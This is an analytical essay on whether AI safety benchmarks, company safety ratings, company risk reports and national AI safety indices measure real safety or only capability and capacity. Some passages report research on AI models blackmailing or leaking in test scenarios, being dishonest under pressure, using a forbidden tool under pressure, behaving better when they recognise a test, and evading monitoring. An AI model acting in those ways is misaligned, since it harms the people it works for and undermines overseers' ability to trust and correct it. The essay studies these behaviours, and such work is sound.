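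Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found a safety score that developers can raise without making a model more capable. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, and scores on the two kinds of test correlate at −0.67 to −0.77. A model that refuses more requests of both kinds can therefore get a better average.

The closest follow-up comes from Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. They tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and measured capability with MMLU and GPQA. (GPQA is in the table above as a benchmark for safety research, so it has changed sides.)

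In the safety benchmark R-Judge, models label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Their scores correlate with MMLU at 0.71 when the measure is accuracy averaged over the two kinds of record, but at only 0.16 when it is the share of safe records labelled correctly, even though the models' answers are the same. Under R-Judge's official scoring rule, a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models.

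Wang and colleagues also tested how models behave in fictional scenarios that tempt them to blackmail someone or leak information. More capable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models, but this shrank to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the group to 40. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34. Neither change was large enough to rule out chance.

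Correlations from small groups of models can be very unstable. The correlation of 0.16 for R-Judge was 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested only nine models. Even with the 26 chat models in the 2024 study, two unrelated scores would show a correlation beyond ±0.39 about once in 20 tries. That study's weaker correlations, including all of the bias figures in the table, are therefore hard to distinguish from zero, while the large ones are much less likely to be due to chance.

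The relationship between sycophancy and capability may have reversed, as adamk and colleagues expected. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a study of 17 models in which larger models and models trained to reason resisted sycophancy better, while alignment training made it worse. But the paper also cites work in which sycophancy increases with scale, so the question is still open.

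Other kinds of bad behaviour show no sign of disappearing as models improve. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it otherwise appears to believe. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to know more facts but be less honest, with a correlation of −0.599 between compute and honesty. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on a public competition to attack agents, found little or no consistent link between capability and robustness. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a human rights benchmark for 15 recent models, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on safety.

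The 2024 finding holds up best for tests of knowledge or recognition, where scores track capability. On tests of what a model tends to do, whether scores rise or fall with capability depends on the behaviour, the scoring rule and the models. The developer also seems to matter, since Wang and colleagues found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety between companies.

### Weak models that look safe

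A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety cleanly, because weak models may avoid harm only by failing at everything. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight smartphone agents at 700 risky moments, such as when a payment screen appears but the user only wanted to download a song. At each one, the agent could act safely (ask before paying), act unsafely (pay), or do nothing useful (tap an irrelevant part of the screen).

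The agent AutoGLM 9B avoided the unsafe action 90.5% of the time, more often than the most capable agent in the test. But it chose the safe action in only 19.0% of cases and did nothing useful in 71.5%.

The correlation again depends on the scoring rule. Across the eight agents, ordinary phone-use performance correlates at 0.62 with the share of safe actions. Its correlation with the share of harmless outcomes is about zero, because incapable agents get full credit for doing no harm. The correlation is 0.24 when the score counts only the moments when an agent did something relevant. Eight agents are too few for precise figures, but the three rules clearly don't measure the same thing.

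Incapacity can also make sycophancy falsely appear to increase with capability. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) tested models on hard mathematics problems that included a wrong hint. GPT-3.5 never followed the hint in 100 problems, while the much stronger GPT-5.1 followed it eight times. The paper attributes GPT-3.5's result to its inability to construct an argument leading to the wrong answer. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 followed the hint 24 to 32% of the time.

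### Adjusting a safety score for capability

An analyst can try to remove capability from a safety score by fitting a line that predicts safety from capability and keeping only the difference between the actual and the predicted score. Suppose the line for a truthfulness test is

predicted score = 20 + 0.6 × capability

Model X has a capability of 90 and scores 76, which is 2 points above the 74 predicted from its capability. Model Y has a capability of 50 and scores 58, which is 8 points above its predicted 50. Y therefore ranks higher after adjusting for capability. This ranking is sensible for comparing how far each developer exceeded what its model's capability would suggest. But X still gives true answers more often, so a patient with a medical question should use X.

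Adjusting for capability can show whether two safety tests share anything else. Wang and colleagues adjusted the results of AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and of a separate jailbreak test. The two still correlated at 0.72, so something other than general knowledge connects them. This is less surprising because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, and it provides little evidence about other kinds of safety.

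The adjustment can also remove the effect of real safety work. Let C be a model's capability and W the safety work behind it, each with variance 1, and let r be the correlation between them. Suppose that the safety score is

S = aC + bW

A line fitted to capability alone has the slope a + br, because capability gets credit for any safety work that goes along with it. What remains after the adjustment is

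S − (a + br)C = b(W − rC)

The variance of this remainder is b²(1 − r²). If the companies with the best models also do the most safety work, with r = 0.8, only 36% of the variance due to safety work remains. This loss is shash42's objection in algebraic form, and it occurs even if capability has no effect on safety (a = 0).

When a safety measure gets worse as models become more capable, adjusting for capability removes the hazard from the score. At a correlation of −0.875, capability accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the models' ranks on WMDP's biology questions. After adjustment, a model with a great deal of dangerous knowledge would look normal for its capability, though it would be no less dangerous.

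The adjustment always leaves some capability in the safety score. As Wang and colleagues note, MMLU and GPQA test knowledge, not planning or tool use. A safety score that depends on planning or tool use will still partly measure capability.

A better approach is to design the test so that ability matters less. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives an agent a task and two tools, a safe one and a forbidden one that would also finish the job. The safe tool always returns an error, and messages increasingly pressure the agent to finish. The forbidden tool needs no inputs, so even a fairly weak agent can use it, and the test mostly records whether the agent does.

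Such a test measures propensity, a model's tendency to behave in a certain way. Risk also depends on what the model is able to do when it behaves badly. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) estimates propensities and capabilities separately and finds that the two together predict performance better than capabilities alone. Suppose one model attempts an attack in 10% of cases and succeeds in 5% of its attempts, while another attempts it in 2% of cases and succeeds in 80% of its attempts. The second model has the better propensity score, but it attacks successfully in 1.6% of all cases, compared with 0.5% for the first.

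## What do ratings of AI companies reward?

Benchmarks test models. Ratings of AI companies look mainly at the organisation behind the model: its policies, its testing programme, what it publishes and how it treats staff who raise concerns. The best known is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute brings out twice a year. These are the results of the summer 2026 edition, with overall scores on the American grade scale, where an A is worth 4, a C is worth 2 and an F is worth 0:

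| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
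| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

Each of the seven reviewers graded only the domains in their own field, giving each company one letter grade per domain. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains. Reviewers could weigh the evidence within a domain however they liked, and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't recalculate the scores with different weights.

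### What the 37 indicators count

The index has 37 indicators. The institute's definitions are clear enough for a reader to sort them into capacity, process and outcome, though the institute doesn't do so itself. Here, standing structures and internal rules count as capacity, and published documents count as process.

| Domain | Capacity | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 0 | 6 | 0 |
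| Current harms | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Safety frameworks | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Existential safety | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Governance | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Information sharing | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | **3** | **29** | **5** |

The three capacity indicators are the company's legal structure, the quality of its whistleblowing policy, and its risk governance (who is responsible for each risk and who oversees them). Four of the five outcome indicators are sets of benchmarks. As the previous section showed, some safety benchmarks partly track general capability. Only one indicator, Major Safety Incidents & Response, records serious harm outside the laboratory, and it also covers how the company responded.

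Several indicators could fit other categories. User privacy would be an outcome if reviewers judged it by actual leaks. The whistleblowing track record covers past incidents, but these affected employees, not users or the public. Military use is closer to exposure, because it partly measures how far a company's models are involved in life-and-death decisions. Counting all three as outcomes would bring the total to only eight of the 37 indicators. Safety research, support for outside researchers and bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws) could equally count as capacity, since they require money and specialists.

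Each domain gets a sixth of the total weight however many indicators it has, so the ten indicators on information sharing together count as much as the four on existential safety. All five outcome measures are in Current Harms, which gets 17%. If reviewers weighted that domain's nine indicators equally, the record of serious incidents would make up less than 2% of the overall score. They probably gave it more weight, since documented harms lowered the grades of companies with otherwise strong benchmark results.

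One test of an index is whether a company's score would get noticeably worse if the company did more harm without changing its policies. This index passes, but only narrowly. If Anthropic's grade for current harms fell from B− to F and nothing else changed, its overall score would drop to about 2.2, and it would still rank second, ahead of Google DeepMind. A pure count of policies wouldn't change at all.

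When the letter grades are converted into numbers, the five domains other than Current Harms correlate with one another at between 0.85 and 0.97. Current Harms correlates with them at between 0.60 and 0.79, and with their average at 0.74. These are not the institute's own calculations, and they are very rough because they cover only nine companies. In so small a sample, a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.94. Reviewers may also have let a good impression in one domain influence their grades in another. Still, five of the six domains seem to largely measure the same thing, which then gets five sixths of the weight. Staffing was double counted in the same way at North Beach.

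There are exceptions. Meta has better grades than Z.ai in four domains, including safety frameworks, since Z.ai hasn't published a framework. Yet Meta gets a D− for current harms and Z.ai a C−. One reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. xAI has also published a safety framework, but it gets an F for current harms after reports that people used its chatbot Grok to create sexual images of minors. Having a framework is clearly different from avoiding harm, and a single overall score hides that difference.

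### Who has the staff and the documents?

At least 13 of the indicators call for specialists or a good deal of money: the six on risk assessment, the four on safety frameworks, and those on internal monitoring, safety research and support for outside researchers. A human uplift trial, for example, is a controlled experiment on how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm. It needs participants, expert graders and careful supervision. (None of the nine companies had run one for the flagship model under review, so for now this indicator doesn't separate large companies from small ones.)

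A start-up with 30 employees and a weak model would fail most of these 13, even if its model could do little damage. It could still publish its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives its model), sign international commitments and answer the institute's survey, because these take few resources.

The index covers only companies that build or have built leading models, with some allowance for regional balance, so this complaint against it is not yet fair. It would become fair if a government or an investor applied the same list to every AI company.

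Among the nine companies, missing documents probably affect ratings more than missing staff. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, finds it difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and has to assume that official company reports are true. For example, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all got an F for governance. Some reviewers found little to evaluate at these companies, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers there.

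Reviewers sometimes give companies credit for having safety staff. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published safety framework, but reviewers raised their grades for safety frameworks slightly because both have dedicated safety teams. The increase rewards capacity, since a safety team's existence doesn't show whether it can delay a release.

The survey also creates a small circularity, because answering it is one of the 37 indicators and the answers serve as evidence for others, such as those on whistleblowing. The five companies that answered hold the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with rank, this would happen once in 126 times. The circularity may not be the reason, since companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to fill in a safety survey. But this time xAI did not answer, for the first time, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Nobody outside the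 panel can tell how much of the fall came from missing answers and how much from xAI's conduct.

### Does the index present capacity as low risk?

The institute's grades don't suggest that risk is low. The highest overall grade is a C+, and no company gets more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Reviewers called the companies' efforts there "entirely inadequate". The institute says it aims to assess how responsibly companies develop and deploy advanced systems, and it grades them against absolute standards, so the best company doesn't automatically get an A.

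The ranking is easier to misread than the grades. One key finding is that Mistral "scored dead last on safety", which a casual reader could take to mean that its models are the most dangerous of the nine. Mistral did badly on safety benchmarks, but it also has no published framework or whistleblowing policy, and its leaders play down extreme risks. Those are good reasons for a low mark on safety practice, but they don't show whether its models can do more damage than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

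The criticism that ratings reward capacity is largely justified in the existential safety domain. Reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy". These three scored above the rest only because of their research record and their support for outside researchers. Several reviewers also described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, at the risk of an irreversible loss of control. Yet these two companies have the best grades in the domain. This isn't a contradiction, since a company that creates more danger can also do more to manage it. But it means the grades in this domain can't be used to rank the companies by risk, and the true order might even be the reverse.

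The overall scores show a similar pattern. The institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as the four companies "racing hardest toward the capability frontier". They are also its top four for safety, with an average score of 2.07, against 0.64 for the other five. The institute doesn't make this comparison, which covers only nine companies and uses a very crude ranking of capability, and whoever drew up the list of four already knew the grades. The comparison fits the suspicion that capacity and hazard rise together, but it doesn't show that the index rewards capability as such, and xAI, which is also in the race to build frontier models, got an F.

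### Other ratings, other winners

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rate only safety frameworks, which are company policies on how to identify and limit catastrophic risks from their models. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment, and a firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

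Anthropic scores highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. xAI scores 16%, Cohere is last at 8%, and the median is 18%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

The clearest disagreement with the AI Safety Index concerns Meta and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind leads Meta by 2.01 to 1.32 in the index but is one percentage point behind in this study. AI Lab Watch, a third rating, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that the other ratings include research output and model cards (the documents that developers publish about each model), while theirs counts only commitments in the framework. Meta makes more explicit promises about modelling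 threats and monitoring models after release, and Google DeepMind leaves itself more discretion. Meta's lead is also small and comes only from governance, where it gets 15% and Google DeepMind gets 11%. The two companies have the same total over the first three dimensions.

An earlier version of SaferAI's rating included model cards and published research. The researchers dropped them partly because large companies publish more, which could tilt the results in their favour. Small companies still struggle with some of the remaining criteria, because a company with few employees can hardly afford an executive risk officer or internal audit. The median score for having an executive risk officer is 0%, and seven of the 12 companies get nothing for internal audit.

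The study measures whether a commitment exists, and the researchers acknowledge how much this leaves out. A company can score well for setting danger thresholds even if they are so high that no model reaches them in time. It can also write a good policy and ignore it. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Its draft framework had specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published a month after the model's release, no longer contained them.

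The researchers suggest that better frameworks could substantially improve safety, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". Their suggestion depends on that assumption, which the study wasn't designed to test.

The study and the AI Safety Index both rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest, but they share an input. For the index's safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on evidence SaferAI supplied, although the institute's own reviewers assign the grades. The index also takes part of its record of safety research from AI Lab Watch.

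The 34% and the B− also cover different periods and different texts. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025. The index's reviewers considered its successor of February 2026, and criticised Anthropic for replacing a promise to pause on its own with a weaker one that depends on its competitors.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores only what companies disclose, for example about training data, computing power and how people use their models. IBM scored 95 out of 100, xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14, and the large frontier developers scored in between. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The AI Safety Index doesn't grade IBM, and its best marks for information sharing go to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The results differ partly because the two indexes count different things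 as openness. The AI Safety Index gives credit for signing international commitments and speaking publicly about extreme risks, which reveals nothing about training data. Neither result is evidence of low risk. For example, a developer could describe a dangerous model in complete detail and earn a very high transparency score.

### When companies say their own risk is low

The reports that companies write about themselves explicitly conclude that risk is low. Anthropic has published several. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), rated the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that by August 2026 the company had raised its rating for misalignment, meaning that a model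 pursues aims its developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which they would need to do serious harm without anyone noticing. The next three concern propensity, including the claim that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Two more are that safeguards would be likely, or at least somewhat likely, to prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave. The last two are that Anthropic has considered enough kinds of threat and that the risk of someone deliberately engineering misalignment is low.

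Much simplified, the core of the argument is a product:

risk = P(model is able) × P(it tries, if able) × P(safeguards fail, if it tries)

The product is small if any one factor is small, so people can agree that the risk is low and disagree completely about why. The reason matters for predicting future risk. For example, invented factors of 2%, 10% and 50% give a risk of 0.1%. If the next model is far more capable and the first factor rises to 60%, the risk becomes 3%, thirty times as high, even though the policies, the safety team and the grades for both are unchanged.

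METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and companies' claims about them, reviewed the misalignment section in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They therefore relied mostly on the first factor in the formula, which offers less protection as models become more capable.

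They had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rater using only public documents would therefore have rated the monitoring too generously.

The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made minor changes in response to its comments but didn't change their conclusions.

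METR had much more access for its next review, on the risk that AI systems take over research and development. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, and adds that these models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ratings of safety frameworks give credit for having thresholds, but an outsider can't easily check whether a company has applied them correctly. In the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers speed up their work.

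Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has, and that it is socially too close to the company. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre which also hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. But METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic in public. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report didn't adequately support its rating of the risk from automated research as "very low". METR (2026) also reviewed a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the tests for misalignment were, since a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

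A deeper problem is that auditors have little to audit. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on alignment benchmarks only because it learned to do so in training.

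### What a grade for a risk report is worth

The AI Safety Index gives Anthropic credit for having outside reviews of its risk reports. This is a sensible way to reward openness, and most of Anthropic's competitors offer much less. But the credit is for having a review, so a company can earn it even when the reviewer finds its argument inadequate. METR had published its objections to the February report before the index stopped collecting evidence on June 3. A mark for the review's content would depend on whether the reviewer accepted the report's conclusion, on what grounds, and how much access the reviewer had.

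A grade for publishing a risk report shows that a company has written down its reasoning and accepted some scrutiny. Publishing also makes errors easier to find, sometimes for the company itself. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had missed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers (automatic filters) meant to guard against chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's report contained alarming information it didn't have to reveal. Marking Anthropic down for each admission would teach other companies to keep quiet, but treating the report as proof of safety would mean ignoring what it admits. A sensible rater would credit the disclosure under transparency and record the gap as a failure.

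If, as METR reasons, the risk from misalignment is low mainly because models aren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, then it is also low for a developer that has weaker models and publishes nothing. That developer may deserve an F for its safety practices, and its models may still be easier to misuse, but the F isn't evidence that those models are more likely than Anthropic's to cause a catastrophe on their own.

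## How do national AI indices turn capacity into safety?

Countries get safety grades too, although only a few are home to the companies that build the most capable models. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and related Beijing institutes, gives 40 countries scores out of 100. The United States comes first with 76.0, the United Kingdom second with 74.6 and China third with 72.7. Denmark is 37th with 19.1.

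The subtitle describes the subject as "AI Safety Readiness", and the researchers say they don't want to divide countries into paragons and laggards. But a reader who sees only the title and the ranking could easily conclude that Americans are much safer from AI than Danes.

The index has six pillars: the governance environment, national safety institutions, governance instruments (laws and technical frameworks), safety research, international participation, and "existential safety preemption". Four of these plainly measure capacity or process. The environment and existential safety pillars also partly measure capacity, although they look more like measures of risk.

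### Why Denmark scores 19 and the United States 76

This is what the index lists for six of its countries:

| Country | Score (rank) | Safety institution | Law / framework | International activities (of 10) | Companies with safety grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 76.0 (1) | Yes | Both | 10 | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta |
| United Kingdom | 74.6 (2) | Yes | Both | 9 | Google DeepMind |
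| China | 72.7 (3) | Yes | Both | 7 | Zhipu AI |
| Germany | 49.4 (9) | No | Both | 5 | None |
| Argentina | 27.9 (13) | Yes | Neither | 0 | None |
| Denmark | 19.1 (37) | No | Neither | 0 | None |

Nine countries have a safety institution. Eight of them hold the first eight places in the ranking, and the ninth, Argentina, ranks lower.

Denmark scores low partly because the index lists only national laws, which leaves out the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024 and applicable in Denmark. The same team's broader index, the *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), published five months later, gives EU countries full marks for having a comprehensive AI law because of that Act. It also places Denmark and Finland, which the safety index ranks 37th and 34th, in the "first echelon" for general governance readiness.

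The top-ranked countries also produce most frontier AI. According to Zeng and colleagues, the United States and China account for about 60% of the large-scale AI systems built in the 40 countries, and the United Kingdom for another 5%. The United States alone had 27% of recorded AI incidents in 2024, down from 31% in 2023. The countries with the most capacity to manage AI risk may therefore also face the most risk.

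A country's AI risk could mean the risk that its companies create for everyone or the risk that its residents face from all the models in use there, but the ranking measures neither. Danes, for example, use American models, so an accident in California could hurt them too, and British safety testing may protect them. The United States therefore isn't necessarily the most dangerous place to live.

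### Cybersecurity policy as an absence of danger

According to the index, the environment pillar "primarily assesses AI safety challenges faced by the country", and a low score means more exposed safety problems. The pillar consists of the number of AI incidents recorded by an OECD monitor and the Global Cybersecurity Index from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. The ITU scores countries on their commitments and capacity, namely their cybersecurity laws, technical bodies, strategies, training and cooperation.

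Suppose a country scores 80 for its incident record and 40 for cybersecurity. If the two parts count equally, its environment score is 60. The government then passes a cybersecurity law and sets up an emergency response team, which raises the cybersecurity score to 60. The environment score rises to 70, so the country appears to face fewer AI safety challenges, even though its incident record has not changed.

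There is a case for including cybersecurity, because a country with well-defended hospitals and power stations will probably suffer less from AI-assisted hacking. Cybersecurity would then count as a safeguard, so the index would need some estimate of how much harm it prevents. A cybersecurity score would also be a poor measure of the risks from deepfakes, biased decisions or a model that escapes its developer's control.

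Cybersecurity policy counts a second time in the pillar for governance instruments. The *Global Index for AI Safety* lists 14 laws and bills on AI safety. Nine have cybersecurity, cybercrime or the security of IT systems in their titles, and none has AI. The researchers acknowledge that laws specifically about AI safety are still scarce. A country with a strong cybersecurity law can therefore get credit both for having the law and, through the ITU's score, for facing fewer problems.

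Incidents carry little weight by comparison. If the six pillars count equally, and so do the two parts of the environment pillar, the incident record makes up a twelfth of the total. A country that went from the best possible record to the worst would lose about 8 points. That could reorder the top three, which are within 4 points of each other, but it would not close the 57-point gap between the United States and Denmark.

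### Points for having a frontier company

Government planning for existential risks from AI makes up 60% of the existential safety pillar. The index describes such planning as "Currently None" in every country. The other 40% comes from the grades that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave companies in 2024 for their existential safety strategies. Anthropic got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and OpenAI a D−, while xAI, Meta and Zhipu AI each got an F.

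These six companies are based in three countries, and the published method has no rule for the other 37. The obvious choice is to give those countries zero. Another option is the AGILE Index's rule for missing data, which fills in a missing part of a pillar from the available parts. The only available part here is government planning, where every country has zero, so both rules give the same result. China also gets zero if an F is worth nothing, which leaves the United States and the United Kingdom as the only countries that can have any points.

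The United Kingdom's points also depend on treating Google DeepMind as British, although an American company owns it. Using the 2026 grades wouldn't give points to other countries, because the French company Mistral and all three Chinese companies got an F for existential safety.

The effect on the ranking is small. Even if the United States got full credit for Anthropic's D+, its best grade, it would gain about 13 points on the pillar and 2 overall. But the scoring is still backwards for a measure of safety, because Norway, which has no company likely to lose control of a frontier model, gets the same zero as a country whose leading developer has no plan for preventing that. A better rule would mark the company part as not applicable for Norway and score only the government's planning.

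### Adding AI development to AI governance

The AGILE Index covers the same 40 countries with 43 indicators in four equally weighted pillars: AI development, governance environment, governance instruments and governance effectiveness. The development pillar counts research papers, researchers, patents, large AI systems, data centres, supercomputers, private investment and newly funded companies.

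Zeng and colleagues start from the principle that "the level of governance should match the level of development". The principle is sensible, but an average can't measure how well the two match. A country with 90 points for development and 50 for governance instruments has the same average as one with 50 for development and 90 for instruments, but only the first has a shortfall in governance. To measure the match, an index would have to compare the two scores instead of adding them up.

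The researchers compare AI development with governance when they sort countries into types. They call Ireland, Israel and New Zealand "Governance Shortfallers" because AI development there has run ahead of laws and institutions. France, South Korea and Canada are "Governance Overachievers". The overall score does not show this distinction, and a country can raise its score by building data centres.

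The development pillar also accounts for much of the lead that rich countries have:

| Pillar | High-income countries | Other countries | Effect on the overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI development | 48 | 24 | +6 |
| Governance environment | 71 | 72 | −0.25 |
| Governance instruments | 58 | 38 | +5 |
| Governance effectiveness | 43 | 46 | −0.75 |
| **Average of the four** | **55** | **45** | **+10** |

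Without the development pillar, the averages would be about 57 and 52, and the gap would shrink by almost half.

### How exposure and readiness cancel out

The near-tie on the governance environment is odd, since it suggests that rich and poor countries face almost identical conditions. In fact, the pillar averages two very different things:

environment = [(100 − incident exposure) + general readiness] / 2

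Exposure is based on the number of AI incidents in a country, both in total and relative to GDP. Readiness combines eight international indices of good government, digital services, human development and sustainable development, none of which is specifically about AI.

The group averages reveal how the two parts offset each other. An environment score of 71 means that readiness is 42 points higher than exposure, because the formula can be rearranged as

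readiness − exposure = 2 × environment − 100

For the other countries, with an average of 72, the difference is 44 points. So if high-income countries are 30 points ahead on readiness, they must be 32 points worse on exposure, and if they are 10 points ahead, they must be 12 points worse. Rounding can put these figures off by a point or two, but the two gaps nearly cancel in every case. Zeng and colleagues confirm that richer countries tend to have higher readiness and that the others tend to have lower exposure.

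The same cancellation appears in comparisons with other indices. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) compares seven indices and many of their components. The AGILE environment pillar correlates at 0.02 with the governance and ethics score from Oxford Insights, at −0.15 with the International Monetary Fund's score for regulation and ethics, and at −0.34 with AGILE's own governance instruments.

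The near-zero correlation is surprising at first, because half of the environment pillar consists of ordinary measures of good government, which on their own would probably correlate well with the Oxford score. It means that the Oxford score rises with incident exposure about as much as with readiness. The negative correlation with governance instruments also fits the idea that countries with more AI have more AI laws and more AI incidents, though they may only have more of their incidents reported.

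A government official looking for weaknesses would therefore learn little from an environment score of 71. It could belong to a country with excellent institutions and many incidents, or to one with mediocre institutions and few incidents. These countries need different policies, and publishing separate scores for institutions and incidents would distinguish them.

The effectiveness pillar covers things such as public trust in AI, women's share of AI researchers, open models and datasets, and papers on AI governance, but it doesn't measure whether fewer people came to harm. China has 2,014 of the influential open models, about half the total. Open models let outside researchers check how a system works, but they also let anyone remove its safeguards, so their number doesn't show whether governance is effective.

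The overall score responds strongly to policy. The United States fell behind China in 2025, mainly because it had repealed an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI, and China now leads by 70.1 to 69.9. The repeal may well have made Americans less safe, but the score dropped because of the repeal itself, without evidence of its effects.

The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) interprets this index circularly. It reports that countries with publicly available governance data, such as regulatory frameworks, score markedly higher on institutional maturity, and concludes that transparency "becomes a driver of progress". But Zeng and colleagues scored governance instruments by searching public documents, so publishing a framework itself raises a country's score. Transparency may also drive progress, but this correlation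 would exist even if it didn't.

### Which sources do the indices share?

The indices look more independent than they are, because their publishers often reuse the same international datasets. For the Global Index on Responsible AI, Adeleke and colleagues publish a full list of outside sources. *Data Critique*, from a project at the University of California, Los Angeles, lists the sources of the Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights. That list is for the older version with three pillars, which Oxford Insights has since replaced with six. Combined with the lists in the two Chinese indices, they give this map:

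| Source | Global Index for AI Safety (2025) | AGILE Index (2025) | Global Index on Responsible AI (2026) | Oxford Insights (older version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU Global Cybersecurity Index | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| World Bank governance indicators | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| World Bank data on digital government | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| United Nations e-government data | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Global Data Barometer | | ✓ | | ✓ |
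| OECD incident monitor | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| DBLP, a database of computer science papers | ✓ | ✓ | | |

The Global Cybersecurity Index appears in all four, so any errors in it push all four in the same direction.

However, a shared source affects an index's total only in proportion to its weight. In the Global Index for AI Safety, the cybersecurity score makes up about 8% of the total if the pillars and their parts count equally. In the Global Index on Responsible AI, background conditions get 30% of the weight, spread over five areas, and cybersecurity is one of five indicators in its area, so it makes up 1.2% of the total. In the AGILE Index, its share is probably less than 1%.

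The AGILE Index and the Global Index on Responsible AI share three World Bank and ITU sources, which make up roughly 5 or 6% of one index and 4% of the other. This overlap alone would produce a correlation of well under 0.1 between the two, so a stronger correlation would need another explanation, such as national wealth.

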